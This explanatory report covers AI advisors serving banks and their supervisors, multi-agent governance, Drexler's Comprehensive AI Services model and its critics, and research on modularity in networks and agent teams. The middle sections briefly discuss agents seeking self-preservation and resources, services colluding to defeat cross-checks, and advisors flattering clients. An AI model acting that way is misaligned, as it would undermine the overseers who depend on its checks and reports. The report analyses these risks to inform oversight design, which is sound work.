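# AI advisors serving different institutions: modular design, interaction and oversight

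## What is an institutional AI advisor, and what does it mean to oversee several of them?

An institutional AI advisor is an AI system that analyses, drafts, checks or recommends on behalf of an organisation such as a bank, a hospital, an insurer or a government agency, while the organisation's staff keep the formal power to decide. An advisor may classify loans, summarise a patient's record, draft a regulatory return or flag returns that look wrong. Overseeing a single advisor falls mostly to the organisation that uses it and the company that supplies it. Oversight changes when organisations with different interests each have an advisor and one advisor's output becomes another's input, as when a company uses AI to write a document and its regulator uses AI to read it. Researchers have seldom studied these interactions directly, and most of the concepts for describing them come from work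 on related problems.

An advisor's principal is the person or institution it works for. Developers commonly build advisors on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can underlie many different products. A bank's advisor and its regulator's advisor can therefore share a foundation model but have different instructions, data and tools.

Some advisors are also agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses "agent" only for systems that repeatedly plan a step towards their task, act through their tools and observe the result. ("Plan" here means only that the system produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.) A program that returns a single summary of a filing is only an advisor, but one that finds a figure missing, queries a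 database and redrafts the summary is also an agent. The difference matters less for oversight than it might seem, because a one-off summary can settle a decision as firmly as an agent's action can.

### From advice to decision

Older statistical tools gave a human decision-maker a number. AI also produces recommendations and can make the decision itself, as *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) points out. *From Information to Delegation* (2026), a study of how consumers use conversational AI for their finances, found that AI mostly shapes people's judgement and rarely executes anything, and it urges regulators to examine that influence too.

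An AI advisor can strongly influence decisions inside an institution, even when a person formally makes them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. The employee may lack the time, context or skill to depart from the assessment, and following it is also a way to shed responsibility.

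Automation bias is psychologists' term for this tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads users to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on advice that is wrong. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

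In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, participants' judgements shifted systematically towards the system's predictions, and shifted more under time pressure. Participants who reported more professional experience relied on the system less. But people also ignore good advice. The same study notes that adoption rates for advice tend to be around 30%, and that experienced staff may make too little use of a system that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. To make the decision themselves, staff have to tell good advice from bad in each case, and requiring a human signature does not by itself help them do that.

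An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), which examines AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary was completely different from the assessment. The social worker noticed because she read the summary, and the interviewee thought the client might otherwise not have received the right care plan.

European law already treats some advice as a decision. The European Union's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled on a case that began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. On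 those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law, since the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given one because it generally lacks the information.

The ruling concerns decisions about individuals, so it does not cover a regulator's choice of which bank to inspect. Regulators still have reason to apply its test to themselves by checking how often the AI's recommendation settles the outcome, whoever signs the decision. VoxEU's *How financial authorities can take advantage of artificial intelligence* argues that an authority that limits AI to low-level advice, with humans in the loop, may get less protection than it expects. Its staff might not understand how the AI represents the financial system, and the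 AI could become a "shadow decision-maker" without anyone having chosen that. This is a prediction based on argument, not on a case observed at an authority.

### A bank and its supervisor

An invented banking example helps distinguish the parties. Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from their owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more capital. Suppose the rules demand 8 euros of capital for every 100 euros of ordinary loans and 4 euros for every 100 euros of safer ones. A bank that reclassifies 500 million euros of ordinary loans as safer then needs 20 million euros of capital for them instead of 40 million.

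The bank's advisor reads the loan files, assigns each loan to a class and drafts the capital filing, which a bank officer signs. The supervisor, the public authority that checks whether banks are sound, has its own advisor. That advisor reviews the filing and recommends whether to inspect the bank, and an official decides.

| | The bank | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | The full loan files, its advisor's instructions, and the classifications it considered and dropped | Other banks' filings, the results of past inspections, and what tends to trigger a new one |
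| Wants | To hold no more capital than it must, and to avoid penalties and inspections | Banks that can absorb their losses, and a good use of its few inspectors |
| May not disclose | Customers' data beyond what the law allows, and its software vendor's trade secrets | Other banks' confidential data, open investigations, and its criteria for choosing whom to inspect |

The table lists what the institutions want. Each advisor has only the objective its principal managed to build into it, which may poorly match what the principal wants.

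Advice can turn into decision on both sides, and on the supervisor's side this is easy to miss. Suppose the supervisor receives 200 filings and its advisor recommends 10 for inspection. Officials study those 10 carefully and overrule a few of the recommendations, so they look independent. But if nobody opens the other 190 filings, the advisor has decided those cases, and the record of overruled recommendations does not show this.

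### Who delegates to what

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) provides a vocabulary for such arrangements. The paper is about the risk of human extinction, but its vocabulary also works at lower stakes. It describes the relation between people and AI as delegation, and labels each case by whether there are one or several human stakeholders, then one or several AI systems. A bank with one advisor is an example of single/single delegation. If the bank uses one advisor to classify loans and another to draft the filing, the delegation is single/multi. When several banks share one fraud-detection system, it is multi/single. When the bank and the supervisor each have their own advisor, it is multi/multi.

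An institution counts as a single stakeholder in this scheme only if it is internally aligned and organised well enough for an AI system to model it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets this condition. The bank may well not meet it, because its lending managers would like generous classifications and its compliance officers want ones that will survive an inspection. An advisor that takes instructions from both departments already serves two stakeholders, not counting the supervisor.

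Critch and Krueger expected single/single arrangements to multiply. The makers of a useful system have reason to sell copies, rivals have reason to replicate it, and outsiders will want a share in controlling it. They set out two views on whether people need new technical tools for a world with many such systems. An optimist can cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed, 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A pessimist can cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. Critch and Krueger don't predict which example will prove the better guide, but they argue for preparing anyway. Unlike rival traders, a bank and its supervisor start with a legal relationship, though it was designed around periodic reports and visits.

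Counting AI systems requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Critch and Krueger call AI units operationally separated when they run on physically or virtually separate computing resources, each with dense connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators and only narrow connections to the others. The two advisors in the example easily meet this criterion, since only a filing passes in one direction and an occasional inspection in the other. The criterion does not depend on who owns the units, and two separated advisors built on the same foundation model may still make the same mistakes. Critch and Krueger also warn against treating a group of separated units as one big agent, because that hides the work of dividing responsibilities among them.

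### Comprehension, instruction and control

In the same framework, successful delegation depends on three human abilities. One is comprehension, the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. The bank can gain some comprehension of its own advisor by running it on old loans whose outcomes it knows, and the supervisor can do the same with old filings. Understanding the other institution's advisor is much harder. Critch and Krueger ask how one party can come to understand a system that another party owns while respecting the owner's privacy, and how it should use a limited number of chances to look. The supervisor has this problem because it sees the final classification of a loan but not the alternatives that the bank's advisor generated, unless it asks for them. The bank sees even less of the supervisor's advisor, although over the years it can learn something from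 which filings lead to an inspection.

Instruction means conveying to a system what it should do. "Classify each loan under the rules" and "classify each loan under the rules, and where they leave room choose the class that needs less capital" may both be lawful, but they will produce different filings. The supervisor cannot give the AI either instruction. It can only write rules for the bank, which then has to turn them into instructions. Economists have long treated the supervisor as a principal and the bank as its agent, in a sense of "agent" unrelated to software. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025), argue that AI adds a link to this chain, since the supervisor tries to control the bank and the bank must control its AI. They add that penalties and bonus clawbacks have no effect on an algorithm. Penalties still matter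 to the people who configure it, but those people may not be able to make the system do what they now have reason to want. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that banks can generally explain how their AI reaches decisions.

Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail. The simplest form is shutting a system down. Critch and Krueger treat it separately from instruction because a power switch has to override every other channel. The bank can turn off its advisor and go back to classifying loans by hand, provided it has kept people who know how. The supervisor might order the bank's managers to turn the advisor off, but it cannot do so itself. The bank has no comparable power over the supervisor's advisor. It can contest an inspection, perhaps in court, but the supervisor's advisor goes on reviewing filings in the meantime. Each institution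 can therefore shut down only its own advisor, and each decides when to do so.

### Three tiers of governance, and a pair that fits none of them

Critch and Krueger's scheme counts parties and systems but does not sort them by who has authority over whom. Reid and colleagues account for authority by sorting deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. They drew this analytical framework from the research literature and from talks with companies. The talks suggested that in mid-2026 organisations still rarely connected agents to one another deliberately.

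Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a bank that runs both a loan classifier and a drafting agent can inspect or change either of them, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules. An agreement sets out obligations, liability and how disputes are handled, and shared infrastructure provides message formats, identity checks and the like. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party may set them, as an online marketplace does for its sellers. Each organisation cannot control the others' agents.

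In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation at this tier to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

The bank and the supervisor fall outside singular governance because neither runs the other's system. They are not strangers on the open internet either, although they can resemble them technically if they share no logs and have no common way to verify what the other has deployed. Federated governance comes closest, with the supervisor as the mediating party that sets the terms. But unlike a seller in a marketplace, a bank cannot leave the arrangement and remain a bank. A marketplace also operates the environment in which the agents meet, while the supervisor need not operate any system that the bank's advisor uses.

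Reid and colleagues treat a platform that introduces its own agents as one more participant. A supervisor with an advisor is then both rule-maker and participant, but the rules do not bind it and the bank equally. The bank has to answer the supervisor's questions, while the supervisor has good reasons not to answer the bank's. Reid and colleagues also assume that organisations cannot see into one another's systems by default, whereas the law lets the supervisor demand access to the bank's. Their tiers were not meant to settle this case, since they explicitly leave regulation and legal doctrine to others.

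The mismatch has practical consequences, most clearly in testing. Reid and colleagues point out that no single participant can evaluate a system that spans several organisations. For federated settings, they suggest compulsory joint tests in a shared environment, with the results open to all the principals. This is sensible among business partners, but a supervisor that agreed to it would show the bank which filings the supervisor's advisor lets through.

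## Why did some researchers expect advanced AI to be built from separate services?

A supervisor could examine a bank's AI advisor more easily if the bank built it from separate parts, such as one that extracts figures from loan files, one that classifies the loans and one that drafts the filing. The supervisor could then test the classifier separately. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that even the most capable AI could be built this way, and that developers were already moving toward this design. The debate that followed has relied almost entirely on argument and on analogies with software and firms, with hardly any experiments.

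### What engineers gain from modules

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why so many complex systems consist of semi-independent parts. Each watch has 1,000 pieces, and phone calls keep interrupting the work. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart completely. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so Hora loses only a few pieces of work at each interruption. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption with each piece, Tempus completes about 44 watches per million attempts. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

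Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. One example is an insulated building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours each room has an even temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior.

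Parts can be tested separately because they are independent in the short run. Over the long run they can still affect each other, just as heat eventually spreads through even good walls. Similarly, two advisors that exchange only filings might look independent in a week-long test and still shape each other's behaviour over several years.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) expected modules to let separate groups work with little communication, let a programmer change one part drastically without changing the others, and let a reader study the system one part at a time. Whether a program has these benefits depends on how its designers divide it.

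Parnas's example is a small indexing program. It takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that results from repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. Most programmers would turn each processing step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing) into a module. But those modules all rely on the same storage format, so changing the format means changing every one of them. Parnas instead built each module around a design decision that the others do not depend on, a criterion he called information hiding. Only one module contains the storage format, and the rest get characters from it through a few simple functions, so a change to the format affects only that module.

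Information hiding can make a program slower, because the computer has to switch between modules much more often. Parnas suggested tools that would merge the modules in the running program and keep them separate in the version that programmers read.

By Parnas's criterion, a bank that divides its advisor into separate parts for extracting, classifying and drafting has probably divided it in the wrong way, because those are processing steps. When the capital rules change, the bank may have to revise all three parts. It would do better to confine the rules to one part that the others consult.

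### Comprehensive AI Services, step by step

Most writing on very advanced AI used to assume a single agent with general abilities that would improve itself until it far surpassed people. Researchers call this an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a different model, called Comprehensive AI Services, in which a collection of services could supply everything people wanted from such an agent. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program.

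Drexler argued that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better network structures. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Developers were already using software to search for network designs. As they automate more of the work, the technology improves faster, which speeds up the automation. Earlier writers had predicted such a loop and called it an "intelligence explosion", but in Drexler's version no system has to rewrite itself.

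Drexler next distinguishes developing a system from using it. A translation system does not need to include the software that trained it, and each released version can stay fixed while engineers test it. A central development process pools data from every copy to make improvements. A thousand self-driving cars collect as much experience in one day as one car would in a thousand days, and the manufacturer can then install the improved software in all of them.

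Over time, services cover more and more tasks, including developing new services. Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new abilities. By that standard, a collection of services that can produce whatever service a client lacks is general, even if each service is narrow. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a minimal example, in which one service provides a model of the world, another plans and a third makes decisions. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal, and one service's output can be another's input.

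A collection of separate services needs a way to match tasks to services. Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. A gap between tiles represents tasks that no service handles yet. A program could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and pick the service nearest to the task, as online shops do when they match a search to a product.

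Drexler also cites a translation network that contained thousands of small subnetworks, called experts, which came to specialise in different aspects of language during training. This shows that dividing labour is efficient, but it supports building AI from separate services less than it seems to. An engineer has to know what a part is for to test or replace it separately, and nobody had specified a role for each expert.

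### What the model implied for safety

Drexler's safety argument depends on tasks being limited. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with a wide range of goals would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Drexler replied that neither helps with a task that ends soon. A translation system's task ends once the sentence is translated, and any computation it does for another purpose slows it down. Developers who optimise the system strongly will therefore tend to remove that extra computation, however capable the system is.

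A collection of services also gives people more places to intervene. Even if nobody can interpret a network's internal workings, its developers can limit what information it receives, what it retains between tasks and how much computing power it has. They can have one service propose a plan and separately developed services search it for faults. Drexler expected such checks to work even among services far more capable than people, as long as the services did not collude.

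A developer can train an advisor to predict each option's results without rewarding it when the client picks a particular option, which removes one incentive for manipulation. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour advisors whose messages please the client. For example, a bank's lending managers may prefer an advisor that rates more of their loans as safe.

Drexler thought that services could still be dangerous. They could help people build dangerous agents or do deliberate harm, and several connected services might together begin to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. Drexler asked for more research on that last possibility. It is the part of the model most similar to a firm's advisor and a regulator's advisor acting on each other's output, but Drexler developed it less than any other part.

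### Can be built, or will be built?

Drexler's report describes how developers work and recommends that they continue. Drexler considered this overlap fortunate, since developers adopt safety practices more readily when the practices do not slow them down. But the overlap can easily lead readers to confuse the claim that developers can build highly capable AI from separate services with the claim that they will. Drexler argued confidently that they can, but was more guarded about whether they will. So many people want to create an AGI agent, Drexler wrote, that somebody would probably do so "unless actively prevented".

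Critics accepted some of the forecast. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. The disagreement was mainly about whether services could compete with unified agents once developers could build both.

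Ngo doubted that advanced AI would be built from separate services, because many complex tasks do not divide neatly. For example, to write a critique of Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and kept changing during the writing. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and hand them to another that writes the essay.

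Ngo allows that advanced AI may have parts, but objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because structures that a system learns in training already outperform the ones people design. Ngo also points out that if parts counted as services even when nobody had specified their roles, each lobe of the human brain would be a service too, and calling something a service would give no information about safety.

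Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, drew a similar lesson from the history of the field, in a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* In computer vision and language processing, systems trained "end to end", directly from input to final output, had overtaken systems with hand-designed stages. Shah expected services to come first, because structured approaches need less computing power, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks later.

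Drexler replied to this kind of argument in his report. End-to-end training suits one task with one measure of success. Conversation, driving and AI research have different inputs, outputs and measures, and Drexler asked what it would even mean to train one system on all of them. Separate training can also improve performance on a single task. A system trained only on driving may not learn to expect a child to chase a ball into the road, because this rarely happens. Children chase balls all the time on playgrounds, so a component that has learned about people in many settings could help.

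Part of this reply is less convincing now that developers of large language models have found that a single training task, predicting the next piece of text, can teach one system to converse, translate and write programs. The playground example has held up better, although it now supports training one model on broad data at least as much as it supports separate components.

Ngo's objection applies to some of an institution's tasks more than others. Classifying loans is fairly easy to separate from the rest of the work, because the rules define what the result has to look like. Judging whether a bank's whole business is sound is harder to separate, like writing the essay in Ngo's example.

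### Economic pressure towards agents

Ngo also expected companies to merge services and remove people from the process, simply because it would be more efficient. Many services need the same underlying abilities, so one system with all of them may be cheaper. Something also has to combine the services for each new task. A system that does this well needs broad knowledge and has to carry out long plans, so it resembles the agent that the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo sees no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, and the owners may give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

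In the report, Drexler distinguishes fast decisions from slow ones. In financial trading or missile defence, the side that waits for a person may lose, so institutions will hand over control. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI that can make them well can also offer a person several good options. Choosing among the options costs little, and Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone forced them out. (Drexler also thought it possible, even likely, that some people would build agents just to make as much money as possible, and called this problem particularly difficult.)

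Human choice might cause significant delays when people have to check every step. Peter McCluskey, another critic whom Hanson quotes, guessed that such checks might delay an AI-developed cure for cancer by hours or by months. McCluskey could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent instead, but found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling.

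Drexler's answer explains why executives would keep the right to decide, but not why they would keep exercising it despite automation bias. A company could keep requiring a human to sign off on every strategic decision while its services gradually merged into the kind of system Ngo described.

### How lumpy will services be?

Hanson framed the dispute as a question about size. A "lumpy" service covers a large set of tasks and would be much less efficient if split up. Economists ask the same question about firms when they study whether a firm will make something itself or buy it. Firms tend to make things themselves when those things must be closely coordinated with their central decisions or are hard to specify in a contract. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so most scholars no longer expect an unregulated economy to end up with a few giant firms. Hanson suspected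 that AI researchers were repeating an old mistake about firms. Beginning programmers make the same mistake when they overestimate how easy it is to build a large system with little internal structure.

The analogy can't predict the size of AI services, because nobody knows how many tasks need that kind of close coordination, but it does suggest that policy can affect it. Hanson lists several things that favour large firms, including the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them. Similarly, if a supervisor demanded a separate approval for each component of a bank's advisor, banks would have a reason to buy a single system that nobody can take apart.

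Efficiency has much less influence on the boundaries between institutions. A bank cannot merge with its supervisor, however much money a joint system would save. So even if Ngo and Shah are right and every institution ends up with one large, undivided advisor, there will still be many advisors with different principals, though they may all come from the same supplier.

### Foundation models and Drexler's reassessment

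Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Some readers took the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest. Four years later, the obvious criticism of this picture was that it left out foundation models, which let developers pay the high cost of training once and spread it over many tasks.

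The difference in cost can be large. If training a model from scratch costs 100 million euros for each task, ten tasks cost a billion. If a foundation model costs 95 million euros and each adaptation 5 million, the same ten tasks cost 145 million, and an eleventh adds only 5 million. Most of the expense comes before the first task, so automation might arrive rather suddenly once somebody has paid it.

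Few companies can afford to train a foundation model, so supply is concentrated even where the products look varied. A flaw in one foundation model can also reappear in the products that other companies build on it, including the AI advisors used by both a bank and its supervisor. Specialised models are still useful, because a small model that handles one task well is cheaper to run than a large general one.

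Drexler returned to the report after OpenAI released GPT-4 and judged that the report's abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything Drexler had anticipated. Drexler had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems. Instead, one general model could translate, summarise and write code, and developers could adapt it to a particular role with instructions or some further training. Drexler concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier.

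Drexler's concessions were mostly about agents. The report had argued that packing every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated. Drexler wrote that large language models had significantly, but not decisively, weakened that argument. They were also evidence that general agents were easier to build than Drexler had thought, and Drexler now thought people would probably build them, even though services had made them less valuable. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more useful or safer than a group of agents with narrower tasks.

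This defence of the services model relies on a broad definition of a separate service. The report defines services by what they do and leaves their implementation open, so one foundation model in ten roles can count as ten services. By that standard, almost any AI product confirms the services model. Parnas's criterion is stricter. If a bank's classifier, drafting tool and error checker run on one foundation model, the bank can replace each of them separately, but an update to the foundation model changes all three at once. The checker may also miss the mistakes that the classifier tends to make.

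Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as many interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a guide to Drexler's recent writing, discusses, among other themes, coordinating small models to outcompete large ones on narrow tasks.

Engineers now combine language models, search tools and agents into "compound AI systems". *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of this work, reports that the components come from separate training runs with no common objective. That supports the claim that developers can build useful AI from separate parts. But the survey lists clean interfaces, which would let an engineer swap one component without side effects in the others, as a priority for future work. It also recommends research on training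 the whole system end to end. Components that have adapted to one another in joint training are likely to be harder to swap, so engineers may have to compromise between the two goals.

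## Has modular design held up as AI models have improved?

"Modular" can describe three things in AI. The parts inside one trained network may each have a distinct job. Several agents may divide a task among them, whether they run on different networks or on copies of the same one. Institutions may also keep their systems separate, whatever the systems' internal design. Evidence about one of these levels rarely settles questions about another. A network with specialized parts could still do a bank's whole job alone, and a bank whose advisor is a team of ten agents could still use the same supplier as the bank's supervisor. Researchers have tested networks and teams of agents extensively since 2025, mostly in laboratories, but the case for lasting separation between institutions still rests on arguments about law and incentives.

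### Parts inside one network

A neural network contains many units called neurons, each of which computes a number from its inputs and passes it on. Many researchers gave up on studying neurons one at a time because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a well-known image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network that has too few neurons to give each concept its own will use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

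In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix several jobs. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Some apparent mixtures developed in simple steps. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on how weak a response still counts and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

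Anthropic published a similar finding a month later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron activates for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John".

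A part with one job is a module in Parnas's sense only if an engineer can also change it without disturbing the rest. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A bank therefore could not expect to remove an outdated capital rule from its model by replacing one neuron. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a related objection in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, saying that neurons act in combination, so knowing what each one does separately might not give a complete picture.

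The amount to read also grows with the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends one of that paper's tests to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rises about twentyfold. So neurons may be easier to label than researchers thought, though someone has to consider more of them for each piece of text as models grow.

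### Why comparisons need equal budgets

Whether an institution should build its advisor as a team of agents is a separate question, which engineers can test directly. Many studies have tested it unfairly by comparing a team that exchanges answers over several rounds with a single agent that answers once. Five agents exchanging answers over three rounds take about 15 model calls. A single agent also improves with more computing, either by reasoning for longer or by answering several times and having a program take the most common answer. A team's advantage in these unfair comparisons may therefore come entirely from the extra computing.

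Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. In one of them, a single agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test. A simple majority vote over five agents' answers was right 74.7% of the time. When the five agents then debated, reading one another's answers and revising their own, accuracy fell to 71.5%. That was 4.5 percentage points better than the single agent but 3.2 points worse than the vote, which used less computing than the debate.

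Across the studies that allowed such a check, the team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared once the single agent could answer several times. Over all 474 comparisons with a baseline of several answers or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average does not describe the whole literature. The nine also include the two studies discussed next, so *PACE* is only partly independent evidence.

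Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Debate scored 56.7% and voting at the nearest available cost scored 58.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. More important for oversight, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of cases after a debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. A supervisor that has several AI checkers review a filing should record each checker's verdict before any of them reads the others', because agreement after a discussion is much weaker evidence than independent agreement.

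### What a message leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that pass between the agents of a team. Since the agents produce M from C, a standard result called the data processing inequality applies:

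I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the amount of information C gives about Y. Suppose C is a 40-page loan file and M is a two-page summary of it. The best possible decision from the file is at least as good as the best from the summary, because anyone with the file could write the same summary and decide from that alone.

The proof assumes that one agent is allowed to read the whole file and can make full use of it. Current models often fail to use everything in a long text, so only tests can show whether a team can do better in practice.

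Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using models from three families and questions that require a chain of several facts. They gave the single agent and each team the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working towards an answer. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right 41.8% of the time on average and the best kind of team 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did clearly better only at 100 tokens, where the models hardly reasoned at all. These results suggest that dividing this kind of question among agents has no benefit, though they give little reason to call teams harmful.

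The single agent seems to have had an advantage mainly because it stayed close to the question. Tran and Kiela compared it with a pipeline, in which each agent does one step and passes its result to the next. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the pipeline got wrong, and the pipeline correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. On those 124, the pipeline brought up nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and in 23 cases it reached the correct answer along the way but didn't report it. The same breadth helped on the 72, where the single agent had often explored too little.

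The pipeline also did clearly better than the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the text with random ones. When they deleted words instead, the single agent stayed slightly ahead, even at the highest level of deletion. So dividing the work may help an advisor that has to read badly scanned files full of misleading fragments, but is less likely to help with files that are only incomplete.

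### Which tasks gain from division

Questions with short factual answers are not much like an institution's daily work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks that require them to use tools and respond to what they find. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps, so a team of agents had to share the steps that a single agent could use alone.

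They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a program simply joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents exchange messages as equals. A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets the other agents message each other directly. The table gives the single agent's average score on each task and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

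| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Running tasks from a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

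On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%), but some effects were very large, in both directions. Teams did better at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

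The Minecraft tasks have few steps, and each depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the materials into place. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up part of the budget.

An institution can apply this distinction to its own tasks. When a supervisor's advisor checks 500 loans against the rules, each check is nearly independent of the others. Tracing one payment through a chain of companies is more like the Minecraft task, because each document determines which one to look for next.

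Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task. This threshold correctly predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either the software or the command-line task, but it is only a rough guide. One kind of team slightly improved results on office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9%, while teams added almost nothing on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored 34.4%. The term in the statistical model that directly links a high single-agent score to smaller gains from extra agents also lost significance under the strictest check, which allowed for there being only six tasks. If the threshold holds, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, but people will probably also give them harder tasks, on which a single agent again does poorly at first.

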